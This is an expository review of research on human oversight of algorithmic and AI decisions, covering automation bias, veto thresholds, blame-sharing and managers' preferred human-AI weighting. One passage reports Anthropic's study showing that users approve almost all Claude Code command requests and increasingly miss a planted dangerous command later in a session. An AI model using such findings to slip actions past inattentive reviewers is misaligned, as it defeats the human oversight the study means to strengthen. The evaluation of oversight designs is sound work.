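A manager who blocks 50% of bad rosters and 10% of good ones has a sensitivity of 1.28. If head office tells this manager to be more suspicious, the manager might lower the threshold for blocking and block 80% of bad rosters but, with the same sensitivity, also 33% of good ones. With the shop's figures and 20% of rosters bad, the veto would still add about 2.2 per roster, no more than before. It would add 4 if the manager blocked 80% of bad rosters and still only 10% of good ones, but that would take a sensitivity of 2.12, and telling the manager to be more suspicious doesn't raise sensitivity.

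### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias in a short review of the research. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A store manager who accepts an understaffed Tuesday shift despite knowing about the delivery makes an error of commission. One who never asks about deliveries because the program shows no warning makes an error of omission.

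Errors of commission can be very common even among professionals. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms (breast X-rays) and showed them ratings suggested by an AI system, 12 of them deliberately wrong. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled very experienced radiologists who had the images in front of them.

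People may defer to any confident advice, whether or not it comes from a machine. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label.

In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a fictional decision about investing in research and development. The executives considered AI-based advice more trustworthy than human advice. It also made them more favourable towards the investment and led them to rate the quality of the decision more highly. Keding and Meissner attribute this partly to trust in the adviser and partly to a belief that the process was more structured. A manager who thinks the process was thorough has less reason to check the result before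 deciding whether to veto it. But the experiment measured reactions to a scenario, so it can't show how often executives would let a bad investment through if they had weeks to examine it and their own budget at stake.

### Rare errors and fading attention

Sometimes a manager is right to let a mistake through. Suppose an oddly thin Saturday shift is ten times as common in bad rosters as in good ones. With the shop's figures, blocking a roster is worthwhile only if it has more than a 25% chance of being bad. When 20% of all rosters are bad, one with a thin Saturday has a 71% chance of being bad, so the manager should block it. When only 2% are bad, the chance is 17%, and the manager should accept it. If that roster does turn out to be bad, an investigator who looks only at that case will see a warning that the manager ignored.

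People also get little practice at catching rare errors. If 2% of rosters are bad, a manager who checks one roster a week will see about one bad roster a year.

People who approve the work of AI agents have the opposite workload, with many decisions in a short time. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, which is a form of prior approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone does not show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. They can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas a single command may mean little out of context.

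To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

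These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. It gave no false-block rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. But anyone who read such a command carefully should have recognised the danger, so the fall during a session suggests that people had stopped reading.

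Many users avoid the approval requests. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point used a mode that skips them or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Notes on the study in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* put the figure at more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions.

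The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, according to the same notes. They seem to have moved from approving every command in advance to using their veto only when they see a problem. This may be a better use of their attention, but the interruption rate does not show how many interruptions were justified or how many errors the users missed.

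### Too little time or information

To notice an error, a person needs a visible sign of it and enough time to look. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, lists poor screen design, short viewing times, lapses of attention, low motivation and lack of training among the things that prevent detection. The referee in Nevada with five minutes for each benefits ruling is an extreme example of time pressure. As a milder example, Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that people who oversee the algorithms that run a service such as Gmail have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

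Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took more effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors. If a manager can accept a roster with one click but must go through six screens to reject it, more mistakes will probably get through, even if the manager understands every roster.

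More information helps only if the manager can use it to check the decision. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations of an AI system's output can increase over-reliance. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone. If a program writes "low demand expected on Saturday", the manager has a reason to agree but no way to test the forecast. If the program puts the customer numbers for the last four Saturdays beside a list of local events, the manager can see in seconds that the forecast doesn't account for the street festival.

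### When a recommendation becomes the default

A manager who has spotted a probable mistake may still let it through, because being wrong after disagreeing with the program is worse for the manager than being wrong after agreeing with it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. The organisation and the decision-maker want the same results, except that the decision-maker suffers an extra personal loss, Δ, after making a mistake by going against the recommendation. This loss might come from an audit or public criticism. It might also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure both against the recommendation.

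In the shop, with G again the gain from a good roster and L the loss from a bad one, the manager blocks a roster when the chance that it is bad is above

(G + Δ) / (G + Δ + L)

With G at 10, L at 30 and no personal loss, the threshold is 25%, which is best for the shop. If the manager also loses the equivalent of 20 in reputation after blocking a good roster, the threshold rises to 50%. A manager who knows about the quarrel between the Saturday staff, and puts the chance of a bad roster at 40%, will now accept the roster, so this private knowledge no longer affects the result.

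*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of a similar effect among bail judges in Kentucky. Before June 2011, the judges could see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, but they received no recommendation. A new policy then recommended not requiring defendants at low or moderate risk to pay money for their release. The risk calculation did not change.

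Albright compared decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants before and after the policy, using high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, as a control group. Lenient decisions rose by 50%. Part of this increase arose because the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the cases in which they had not, the recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, those near the line between moderate and high risk.

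A second check supports the result. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with only minor charges and no risk factors, for whom the prediction gave the judge no new information.

If judges used recommendations only as information, adding one to an unchanged prediction should have had no effect. Albright attributes the effect to reduced liability, since a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. This fits the data, but court records do not show judges' reasons, and some judges may have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted. The result also does not show that decisions got worse, since bail judges elsewhere mostly did worse than a program when they overrode it.

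Albright's explanation is probably compatible with the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the human operator takes the blame for a machine's failure, because people expect different things of different roles. The public expects a pilot to save the aircraft when the automation fails, whereas a judge who follows an official recommendation has done what the policy asked. A manager with a veto could be in either position, depending on whether the employer describes the job as catching errors or as keeping the process moving.

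Office procedures can create the same imbalance. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called IPIC to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, an article by the campaign group Privacy International, which obtained internal documents, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group fears that officials with targets and a backlog will accept recommendations without examining them.

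The Home Office says it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and encourages them to reject any that are not appropriate. The ICO, Britain's information regulator, quotes this account in a document about the case. But officials with many cases to get through still save time by accepting recommendations, even if nobody counts how many they accept. Figures on how often they reject recommendations, and how often they are right to do so, would help settle the dispute.

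### Green's critique of oversight policies

Some researchers conclude that governments should stop relying on human overseers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot do what the policies expect of them, partly because automation bias persists after training. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Agencies and software suppliers can then avoid responsibility, and frontline staff get the blame.

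Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve this justification and evidence through a democratic process. Under these rules, Nevada could not cite the referee's signature as a safeguard until it had shown that referees catch errors in five minutes.

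*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to an irony that supports Green: organisations often introduce AI because people make mistakes, then ask the same people to oversee it. But it also cites cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors. The Pennsylvania hotline workers were also less likely to follow risk scores that were incorrect. Whether oversight works therefore depends on how it is set up, and an organisation can test its own setup.

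*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company meets the human-oversight rules in the EU's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has warned the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers can observe overseers at work and record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. A checklist is inexpensive, but a company could pass it even if its overseers catch no errors.

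Observation is expensive. Companies may have to repeat it whenever the software or the staff change, and small firms may lack the expertise. Observation also requires agreement on what counts as an error. Researchers can establish whether a command would delete a database, but people disagree about whether weekend shifts are distributed fairly.

Even so, observation is much closer to the purpose of oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which supervises the EU's own institutions, defines effective oversight as human involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which no checklist can establish. Green also wants agencies to do testing before they adopt a system, so the two sides disagree less about whether oversight can work than about who must prove it works, and when.

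### Remedies for missed errors

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But a manager who writes a full roster before opening the program's version saves no time. It would be quicker to note which days need extra staff and then compare the notes with the program's roster. An employer could also reserve the full method for serious decisions, such as dismissals.

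Training has a weaker record. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes its benefits as inconsistent, along with those of confidence scores, which show how sure a system is of its output. The strongest evidence for training comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. The public switched from their own answer to incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. However, the cadets were at least as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice, so some of the difference may reflect general scepticism. The cadets also weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so they may have differed from the public before their training.

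Employers can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among real decisions, as Anthropic did. They also need to include some decisions known to be good, because otherwise a reviewer who blocks everything would get a perfect score. The test needs a fair number of cases. If a reviewer catches half of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A store manager who sees one roster a week would need a year to review 50, so the shop would do better to test managers on old rosters in one afternoon.

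Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert by making errors more frequent, and give them practice if someone tells them afterwards what they missed. But a planted error must never take effect. Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. Under a veto by exception, the employer would need a second barrier to stop a planted dismissal that the manager failed to block.

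When managers notice errors but let them through, the employer has to change the consequences of objecting. The simplest step is to ask for the same explanation whether they accept or reject a decision. But if each explanation takes two minutes, a reviewer with 400 cases would spend more than 13 hours writing them and would soon be pasting in a standard sentence. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections would remove the imbalance and take much less time.

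Employers can also protect people who object, as the EU's Platform Work Directive requires for those who oversee platforms' automated systems. In the McLaughlin and Spiess model, such protection works by reducing Δ, the extra loss after a mistaken objection. A ban on dismissing objectors removes only part of that loss, because a manager may still fear looking foolish or losing a promotion.

Penalties for accepting bad decisions can offset the remaining loss, but they may have to be severe. In the shop example, a manager who personally loses 20 after wrongly blocking a roster would have to lose 60 after wrongly accepting one for the threshold to return to 25%. Few people would want a job on those terms, and it is fairer to remove the penalty for wrongly blocking a roster than to add one for wrongly accepting it.

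McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the system should sometimes make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Such a recommendation contains little information but still discourages the person from disagreeing. Without it, the person can use their own knowledge free of that pressure. For example, the scheduling program could leave the shifts blank in the week of a street festival, and the manager would fill them in. This approach requires the person to have the power to override. So far, the argument for it rests on a theoretical model.

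Finally, employers can give people the final say early. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) describes an experiment from *Incentive Contracts and the Timing to Introduce Flexibility on Employee Learning*, a paper by Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong. In online tasks that simulated work with AI, 161 participants could overrule the system either from the start or only later. Those with early control were more motivated and learned more about the task, especially when their pay depended on results. The researchers believe these participants came to better understand how the system reached its decisions.

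The radiologists' results are a reason for caution, because the least experienced were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions. A new store manager could practise on old rosters with known outcomes, or start with a veto over quiet weeks, when a mistake does little harm. A short online experiment can't show whether early practice still helps months later, when errors are rare and the manager has accepted fifty rosters in a row.

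## How much of the decision do managers want to keep?

Most managers are willing to share decisions with software if people keep the larger part. *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues, 2021) describes five studies, with a total of 1,025 managers, on how much weight people and machines should each have in a decision. Managers found sharing decisions with machines more acceptable as the human share rose to about 70%. Increasing it further made little difference.

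This average combines groups that want quite different things. About 30% of the managers wanted full human control, 50% wanted a human majority, 15% wanted equal weight, and 5% wanted the algorithm to have the majority. A company that imposed a 70/30 split on everyone would give the algorithm a say in decisions that nearly a third of these managers wanted humans to control fully.

The answers also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The managers were presumably thinking of programs that produce scores and forecasts, and people who now work with AI agents may answer differently.

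Managers' preferences also depend on the task. *AI adoption in public administration* reports an experiment in which public-sector managers preferred AI to support decisions rather than make them, alone or jointly with a person. They were more hesitant about using AI for tasks that call for interpersonal skills than for technical ones. Pevcin, Hržica and Debelak (2025) found that public managers particularly wanted AI to assist rather than replace them in strategic planning, coordination and reporting. They also reported a continuing tension because they tended to switch between assistance and automation as tasks changed.

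### What a 30% weight leaves unclear

A manager who gives software 30% of the weight might mean that it should decide three cases in ten, do some of the preparatory work or contribute to a joint score. *Trust and AI weight* (2025), a pair of studies from Jinan University in China, adapted Haesevoets and colleagues' scenario and specified a joint score, in which the manager and an AI agent each score job applicants and the final score is a weighted average of the two.

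Suppose the manager gives applicant A 80 points and applicant B 90, while the AI agent gives A 90 and B 80. With equal weights, both applicants score 85. If the manager's scores count for 70%, A gets 83 and B gets 87, so the manager's preferred applicant wins.

The AI agent's favourite can still win if the agent scores the two further apart. Let w be the agent's weight, m the manager's margin in favour of B and s the agent's margin in favour of A. A wins if

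ws > (1 − w)m

When w is 30%, the agent overrides the manager only if its margin is more than 2.33 times the manager's. For example, if the manager rates B 2 points above A, the agent prevails by rating A 5 points above B. A 30% weight therefore gives the agent control mainly when the manager is almost indifferent.

A manager with a veto could stop candidate A's appointment, no matter how highly the agent scored A, but could not use the veto to appoint candidate B.

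A manager who knows the formula can also override it by giving the favourite 100 points and everyone else zero. If the manager has 70% of the weight, the favourite gets at least 70 points and nobody else can get more than 30. This works with any share above half. Under this scoring rule, the 80% of managers who wanted full control or a majority were asking for enough weight to get their way every time, if they were prepared to exaggerate.

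A yes-or-no decision, such as a dismissal, can't be made by averaging the manager's and the program's judgements. If the manager has 70% of the vote and the program 30%, the manager's choice always decides the outcome.

Named roles are clearer than percentages. NIM, a research institute in Nuremberg, describes five, from "no AI involved" through "assistant", "collaborator" and "project manager" to "manager", based on how capable and independent the AI is. An assistant performs certain tasks while people control the whole process. A survey could be even more precise by asking managers whether the system should wait for their approval or act unless they step in, which the 70/30 result does not show.

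### Trust and the weight given to AI

*Trust and AI weight* asked participants to choose, on a slider from 0 to 100%, how much weight an AI agent should have in a decision. Its abstract calls them managers, but they were MBA students, of whom 56% in one study and 60.5% in the other held management posts. On average, the 111 people in the recruitment study gave the agent 42%, and the 210 in the performance-appraisal study gave it 49%. In both studies, the managers gave it slightly more weight than the other students did.

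These figures are well above 30%, but they don't show that managers have become more willing to share decisions. The participants came from one business school in south China. Just before using the slider, they read a worked example in which the person and the agent each had 50%, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle.

People who trusted AI more gave it more weight, with a correlation of about 0.55 in both studies. Some of this correlation arises because one of the three questions about trust asked how likely participants were to accept decision-making advice from AI, which is close to asking how much weight they would give it. Participants also answered everything in one sitting, so the correlation cannot show that raising managers' trust would make them give up more of a decision.

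The appraisal study also asked how much free will participants thought AI had. Among those who thought it had more, trust was less closely linked to willingness to work with AI, which the researchers attribute to a sense of threat. But these participants also tended to give AI more weight, with a correlation of 0.54 between perceived free will and weight. The study therefore gives little reason to think that managers keep more of the decision for themselves because an AI agent seems independent.

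### A small amount of control

People may care more about having some control than about how much they have. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this with a forecasting task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Their term "algorithm aversion" means people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even if it does better than a person.

In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a maths test and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Before starting, they chose whether to use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied what participants who chose the model could do with its forecasts.

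| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model (laboratory) | Chose the model (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Being allowed to adjust the forecasts by up to two percentiles was almost as attractive to participants as being allowed to adjust them by up to ten, although two percentiles could correct very little of a typical error of 17.5. Participants with the two-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

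In a third experiment, forecasts that people adjusted were more accurate than those they made themselves, but not clearly more accurate than the model's. In the first round, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. Unlimited adjustment made the forecasts worse than the model's own, while adjustment by up to ten percentiles made no clear difference. In the second round, participants chose their own method. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for those who made limited adjustments, 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who made unlimited adjustments and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves.

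An employer who can make people use a system may gain no accuracy by letting them adjust it. If people are free to ignore the system, letting them make limited adjustments can improve results by making them more willing to use it. At Zalando, the algorithm's prices applied by default, so the company did not need each manager's consent.

A right to adjust can also be too limited to be useful. Suppose the clothing chain lets store managers move two shifts in each roster. They may accept the program more readily, but moving two shifts won't be enough in a week when the program has missed a street festival. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks, as the car-parts merchants did about new products. An employer could therefore get managers to accept a program while giving them almost no power to correct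 its serious mistakes.

The participants were laboratory volunteers, whose average age was 22, and online workers, not managers with a reputation to protect. Their wish for control also had little to do with algorithms in particular. In a further study, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%. When the forecasts came from another person, it raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. With or without the right to adjust, people were more willing to use the algorithm's forecasts than the other person's.

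### When leaders don't know who made the decision

Leaders may like decisions made by AI and still not want AI in charge. *AI Leadership* (Stock-Homburg, 2025) reports two online experiments on leadership by generative AI, with 304 and 301 participants. Leaders preferred the AI-generated decisions when they did not know the source, but favoured human leaders when they did.

Prejudice is one explanation, since the preference changed when only the information about the source did. But leaders have reasons to care about the source that don't appear in the wording of a decision. Somebody has to explain a refusal to the employee and answer for it if it turns out badly. A leader can consistently think that the AI's decision is better and that a person should make it.

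The senior executives in Keding and Meissner's experiment, by contrast, trusted investment advice more when it came from AI, but they remained in charge whatever the source. The two results suggest that leaders object less to using AI's judgement than to giving it authority over the decision, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

If that is right, many leaders would be comfortable with AI that drafts a decision for a person to approve. Stock-Homburg likewise recommends research on leadership that combines AI's suggestions with human decisions. However, a preference stated in an online scenario does not show which decisions would have worked better with a real team. People also tend to stop checking when they approve good drafts every day.

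### Sharing the blame

Managers who want to share the blame for a decision have a reason to give up some control over it. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this in *Managerial advice-taking* with 143 managers from German-speaking countries, all of whom had a budget and at least one subordinate. The managers played the head of a business that makes walking aids and had to forecast next year's sales. An adviser, described as either a human marketing expert or an AI system, recommended a deliberately poor figure, based on a forecasting method that lagged behind a rising trend.

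If the final forecast was wrong by more than 10%, the board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification. Some managers, however, did not have to justify anything if they left the adviser's figure unchanged. Doing so protected them from blame but meant a worse forecast and a slightly smaller payment.

With a human adviser, the excuse nearly halved the average adjustment, from 5.1% to 2.8% of the recommended figure. With an AI adviser, the average was 5.2% without the excuse and 6.0% with it. If managers had only wanted to avoid writing a justification, the excuse should have reduced adjustments equally with both advisers. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers expect their superiors to accept a person as a scapegoat more readily than a program.

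The evidence for this difference between human and AI advisers is thin. Only 23 managers could blame a human adviser and 33 could blame an AI adviser, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Managers who could blame their adviser also said they felt less responsible for the forecast whether the adviser was human or AI, which fits the explanation poorly.

The Kentucky bail judges, by contrast, seem to have used an algorithm's recommendations to protect themselves from blame. Those recommendations had the authority of official policy, whereas the AI system in the walking-aid business only provided advice. Managers can probably blame software more easily if head office has told everybody to follow it.

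Managers may find it easier to blame software that they are comfortable dealing with. Among managers who could blame the AI adviser, those who felt comfortable interacting with such systems adjusted its figure by 4.5% on average, compared with 6.9% for the rest. This result is also statistically weak, and the AI adviser existed only as a written description. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a language model that can generate arguments for its forecast.

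### Aversion to algorithms, or to giving up one's own judgement?

If managers simply disliked algorithms, they would want to keep more of a decision for themselves when sharing it with software than when sharing it with a human colleague. Research on the general public is mixed. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, despite the common belief that people distrust algorithms.

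Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) argue in *Not So Averse After All* that the usual experiments exaggerate people's aversion to algorithms. In these experiments, people typically make their own forecast and then decide whether to replace it with an algorithm's. Those who refuse may be attached to a forecast they put effort into, or may trust it because they know how they reached it. They might refuse a colleague's forecast for the same reasons.

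To remove this attachment, Kotzian and colleagues gave 138 practitioners two ready-made forecasts of a division's sales growth. A management accountant predicted 4.2%. The other forecast, 5.9%, came from either a second accountant or an AI. The practitioners then reported their own figure to top management. When both sources had been equally accurate in the past, the average figure was 4.70% if the second forecast came from an accountant and 4.66% if it came from AI.

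These averages imply that the second forecast had a weight of about 27% when it came from AI, since a reported figure of 4.66% is 27% of the way from 4.2% to 5.9%. The weight was about 29% when the forecast came from a second accountant. If the second source had the better record, the weights were 30% for AI and 40% for the accountant, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

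The AI forecast received close to the 30% weight that managers were willing to give machines in the studies by Haesevoets and colleagues, but so did the forecast of a second accountant with the same record. Managers may therefore prefer a 70/30 split partly out of ordinary caution about a second opinion. The comparison is imperfect because the practitioners were weighing two other people's forecasts, or a person's and a machine's, and had no judgement of their own to defend.

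Kotzian and colleagues also report that practitioners noticed when an accountant had a better forecasting record but overlooked it in an algorithm. On a seven-point scale, a better record raised the accountant's rating by 0.46 and the algorithm's by 0.21. Even the larger effect was only marginally significant, so this is weak evidence that managers ignore good software.

A larger study of hiring supports the main finding. In a survey experiment reported in *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, 538 public managers gave equal weight to advice from AI and from a person. When reminded that discrimination in hiring is unlawful, they may have prioritised the AI advice.

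### What managers say and what they do

Trust predicted how much weight people said they would give AI in the Chinese studies, but in the forecasting experiment by Kotzian and colleagues it had no effect on how much participants used a forecast. The practitioners also assumed that their superiors would be more sceptical of an algorithm than of a person, but this did not affect the figure they reported. That result fits poorly with the blame explanation, although these practitioners did not have to justify mistakes.

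Managers with real power to overrule a system do so at very different rates. Those at Zalando overrule a small share of prices, while those at the car-parts retailer overrule most of the proposed removals. These rates do not show how much of the decision the managers wanted to keep, because a manager may rarely overrule a program but care a great deal about being able to, or may overrule it every day and wish it were better.

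A company could learn more by giving managers a choice with consequences. The clothing chain might offer its store managers either a finished roster or one they can change in exchange for an extra hour's work each week. Their choices would show how many value control enough to work for it, and comparing the resulting rosters would show whether those managers use that control well.

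## How do leaders see their role as more of it is automated?

Leaders tend to welcome software that gives them better information but are warier of software that deals with their staff for them. Many would let it send routine messages or collect simple answers, but would keep sensitive conversations for themselves. It is less clear how they would react to a system that set targets and gave feedback by itself, because few leaders have worked with one and most studies ask them to imagine it.

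Sociologists and psychologists use role theory to study how people behave in groups, and it can also help describe what automation changes. A role is the set of expectations that people attach to a position. For example, a store manager's staff expect fair shifts and a manager who listens, while head office expects the manager to keep wages within budget. Role conflict arises when the manager cannot meet both sets of expectations, such as when head office wants to cut hours that staff were counting on.

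Role ambiguity arises when managers do not know what other people expect of them. For example, a store manager may have a clear veto by exception over the roster, but nobody has said whether the manager is supposed to read it first. If the roster turns out badly, head office may think the manager failed to check it, while the manager thought checking was no longer part of the job.

Automation can also change what managers do without changing what others expect of them. Staff who dislike a roster will still complain to the store manager, even if the manager had no part in drawing it up.

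### Four roles for one system

Jünke and Möller (2026), in *Beyond stuck in the middle*, studied what role an automated leader would have in a traditional organisation. They interviewed 24 leaders for a total of 31 hours and held three focus groups with employees. The leaders and employees expected the system to fill several roles within the same organisation: "algorithmic authority", "collaborative co-leader", "automated leader-assistant" and "obedient operator".

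The table uses a sales target for Anna, the Saturday employee, to show what each role could mean. How the work is divided and who holds the veto are interpretations of the four role names, not findings from the interviews.

| Expected role | What the program does | What the store manager still does | Who can stop the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic authority | Sets a binding target | Explains it and helps Anna reach it | Somebody above the manager, or nobody |
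| Collaborative co-leader | Works out the target with the manager | Adds what the program doesn't know about Anna | The manager, if people have the last word |
| Automated leader-assistant | Prepares a target and the figures behind it | Decides, and talks to Anna | The manager, by not accepting the proposal |
| Obedient operator | Sends Anna the target the manager has chosen | Makes the whole decision | The manager, by cancelling the instruction |

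A manager hardly needs a veto over an obedient operator, because the manager has already made the decision. An assistant acts with prior approval. With a co-leader, the organisation has to specify in advance whose decision stands if it and the manager disagree. An algorithmic authority would lose its authority if every store manager could block its targets at will, so someone higher up, such as a regional manager or the human resources department, would have to hold the veto.

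One of the thirteen design requirements that Juenke and colleagues published in 2025, "autonomous operation with human veto", fits none of the four roles exactly. A system that waits for someone to accept each proposal is not operating autonomously, so the phrase seems to describe a veto by exception. Such a system would have more freedom than an assistant or an operator, but less power than an authority.

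The phrase also leaves open which human has the veto. Most obviously it is the leader whose work the system has taken over, but it could also be an employee who is able to refuse a target, or a staff representative.

The two papers very probably use the same interviews. Both report 24 leaders and three employee focus groups, and they have the same lead author, whose name the earlier paper spells Juenke. The earlier paper also mentions a fourth focus group, which checked the results. The four roles therefore come from a second analysis of the same interviews and are not new evidence of the wish for a veto. Twenty-four German leaders are enough to reveal a range of expectations, but too few to show how common each one is.

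Some of the thirteen requirements are hard to combine. The list includes both personalisation and privacy, but a system needs to know a lot about Anna to adapt its feedback to her. The list also includes transparency and "no visible control function". If the latter means that staff should not feel watched, a transparent system can meet it only by limiting how much it monitors them, because it would have to disclose any monitoring.

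A manager's veto makes the privacy problem worse. Suppose Anna tells the system that she can't meet a higher target because she is caring for her father, and negotiates a lower one. To judge whether that target is reasonable, the manager would have to read what she said. The organisation could show the manager only the target, but then the manager might block it because they don't know the reason for it.

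Jünke and Möller warn that the mixed expectations create a high risk of role conflict and ambiguity. Suppose the program raises Anna's target by 20% just before building work closes half the shop. Anna sees the program as an authority and accepts the target without question. The store manager sees it as an assistant and assumes nothing important happens without the manager's approval. Head office sees it as a co-leader and assumes the manager has discussed the target with the program. The manager has a veto and a good reason to use it, but everyone thinks someone else has checked the target.

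People can also give the program conflicting instructions. If the store manager tells it to lower Anna's target while head office has set it to increase sales, a program acting as an obedient operator would follow the manager, and one acting as an authority would follow head office. The designers must decide which instruction takes priority, and their choice also determines how much authority the manager has, perhaps without anyone telling the manager.

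An organisation could avoid some of this confusion by choosing the system's role separately for each task. The scheduling program might make the final decision on legally required rest periods but only propose the weekly roster. If an employee needs a day off for a funeral, the program might follow the manager's decision.

The leaders and employees placed automated leaders in middle management. Middle managers pass on goals from above and deal with the people who have to meet those goals, so they are already prone to role conflict. If software took that position, the person with the veto might be a regional director who had never met Anna. The store manager, who knows her, might work alongside the program or even under it. Leaders who ask for a human veto probably picture themselves holding it, but in this arrangement they might not.

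The target-setting agent that Jünke and colleagues built has an avatar and can use different leadership styles. These are based on "situational leadership", the idea that a leader should direct an inexperienced employee closely and give a capable one more freedom. The researchers asked people to think aloud while using the agent, and drew on the comments to derive three design principles, on how users interact with the agent, its social identity and its appearance.

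None of these principles settles when a human leader may step in, and the timing matters for agreed targets. If Anna and the agent agree on a target of 10% more sales and the manager then vetoes it, the company has gone back on an agreement with her. She would have little reason to negotiate seriously with the agent again. It would be better for the manager to set limits beforehand, such as a maximum rise of 15% for any target, and let the agent reach a firm agreement within them.

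### Letting AI speak to staff

Some leaders already have digital stand-ins. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) mentions AI avatars of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn. Companies such as Zoom and Otter.ai have tried stand-ins for meetings and briefings, and surveys suggest the practice is spreading to middle managers.

Such tools could save leaders a great deal of time. Studies suggest that chief executives spend 70–85% of their working hours communicating with other people, according to *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2026). An assistant can also hold hundreds of conversations at once. The paper reports four studies, with 2,507 participants in total, on whether leaders would use an assistant that deals with employees by itself, rather than one that helps a leader to write a message. The researchers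 preregistered all four studies, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

The first study asked 206 managers in American organisations to picture an AI assistant that would regularly contact their staff and collect feedback for them. On average, they were willing to use it 44% of the time and would otherwise ask their staff directly. Raveendhran and colleagues compared this with an even split and concluded that leaders were reluctant. The difference from 50% is statistically significant but small, and a manager who collected 44% of feedback through software would be using it a lot. Responses also varied widely, with 16.5% of the managers saying they would not use the assistant in any situation.

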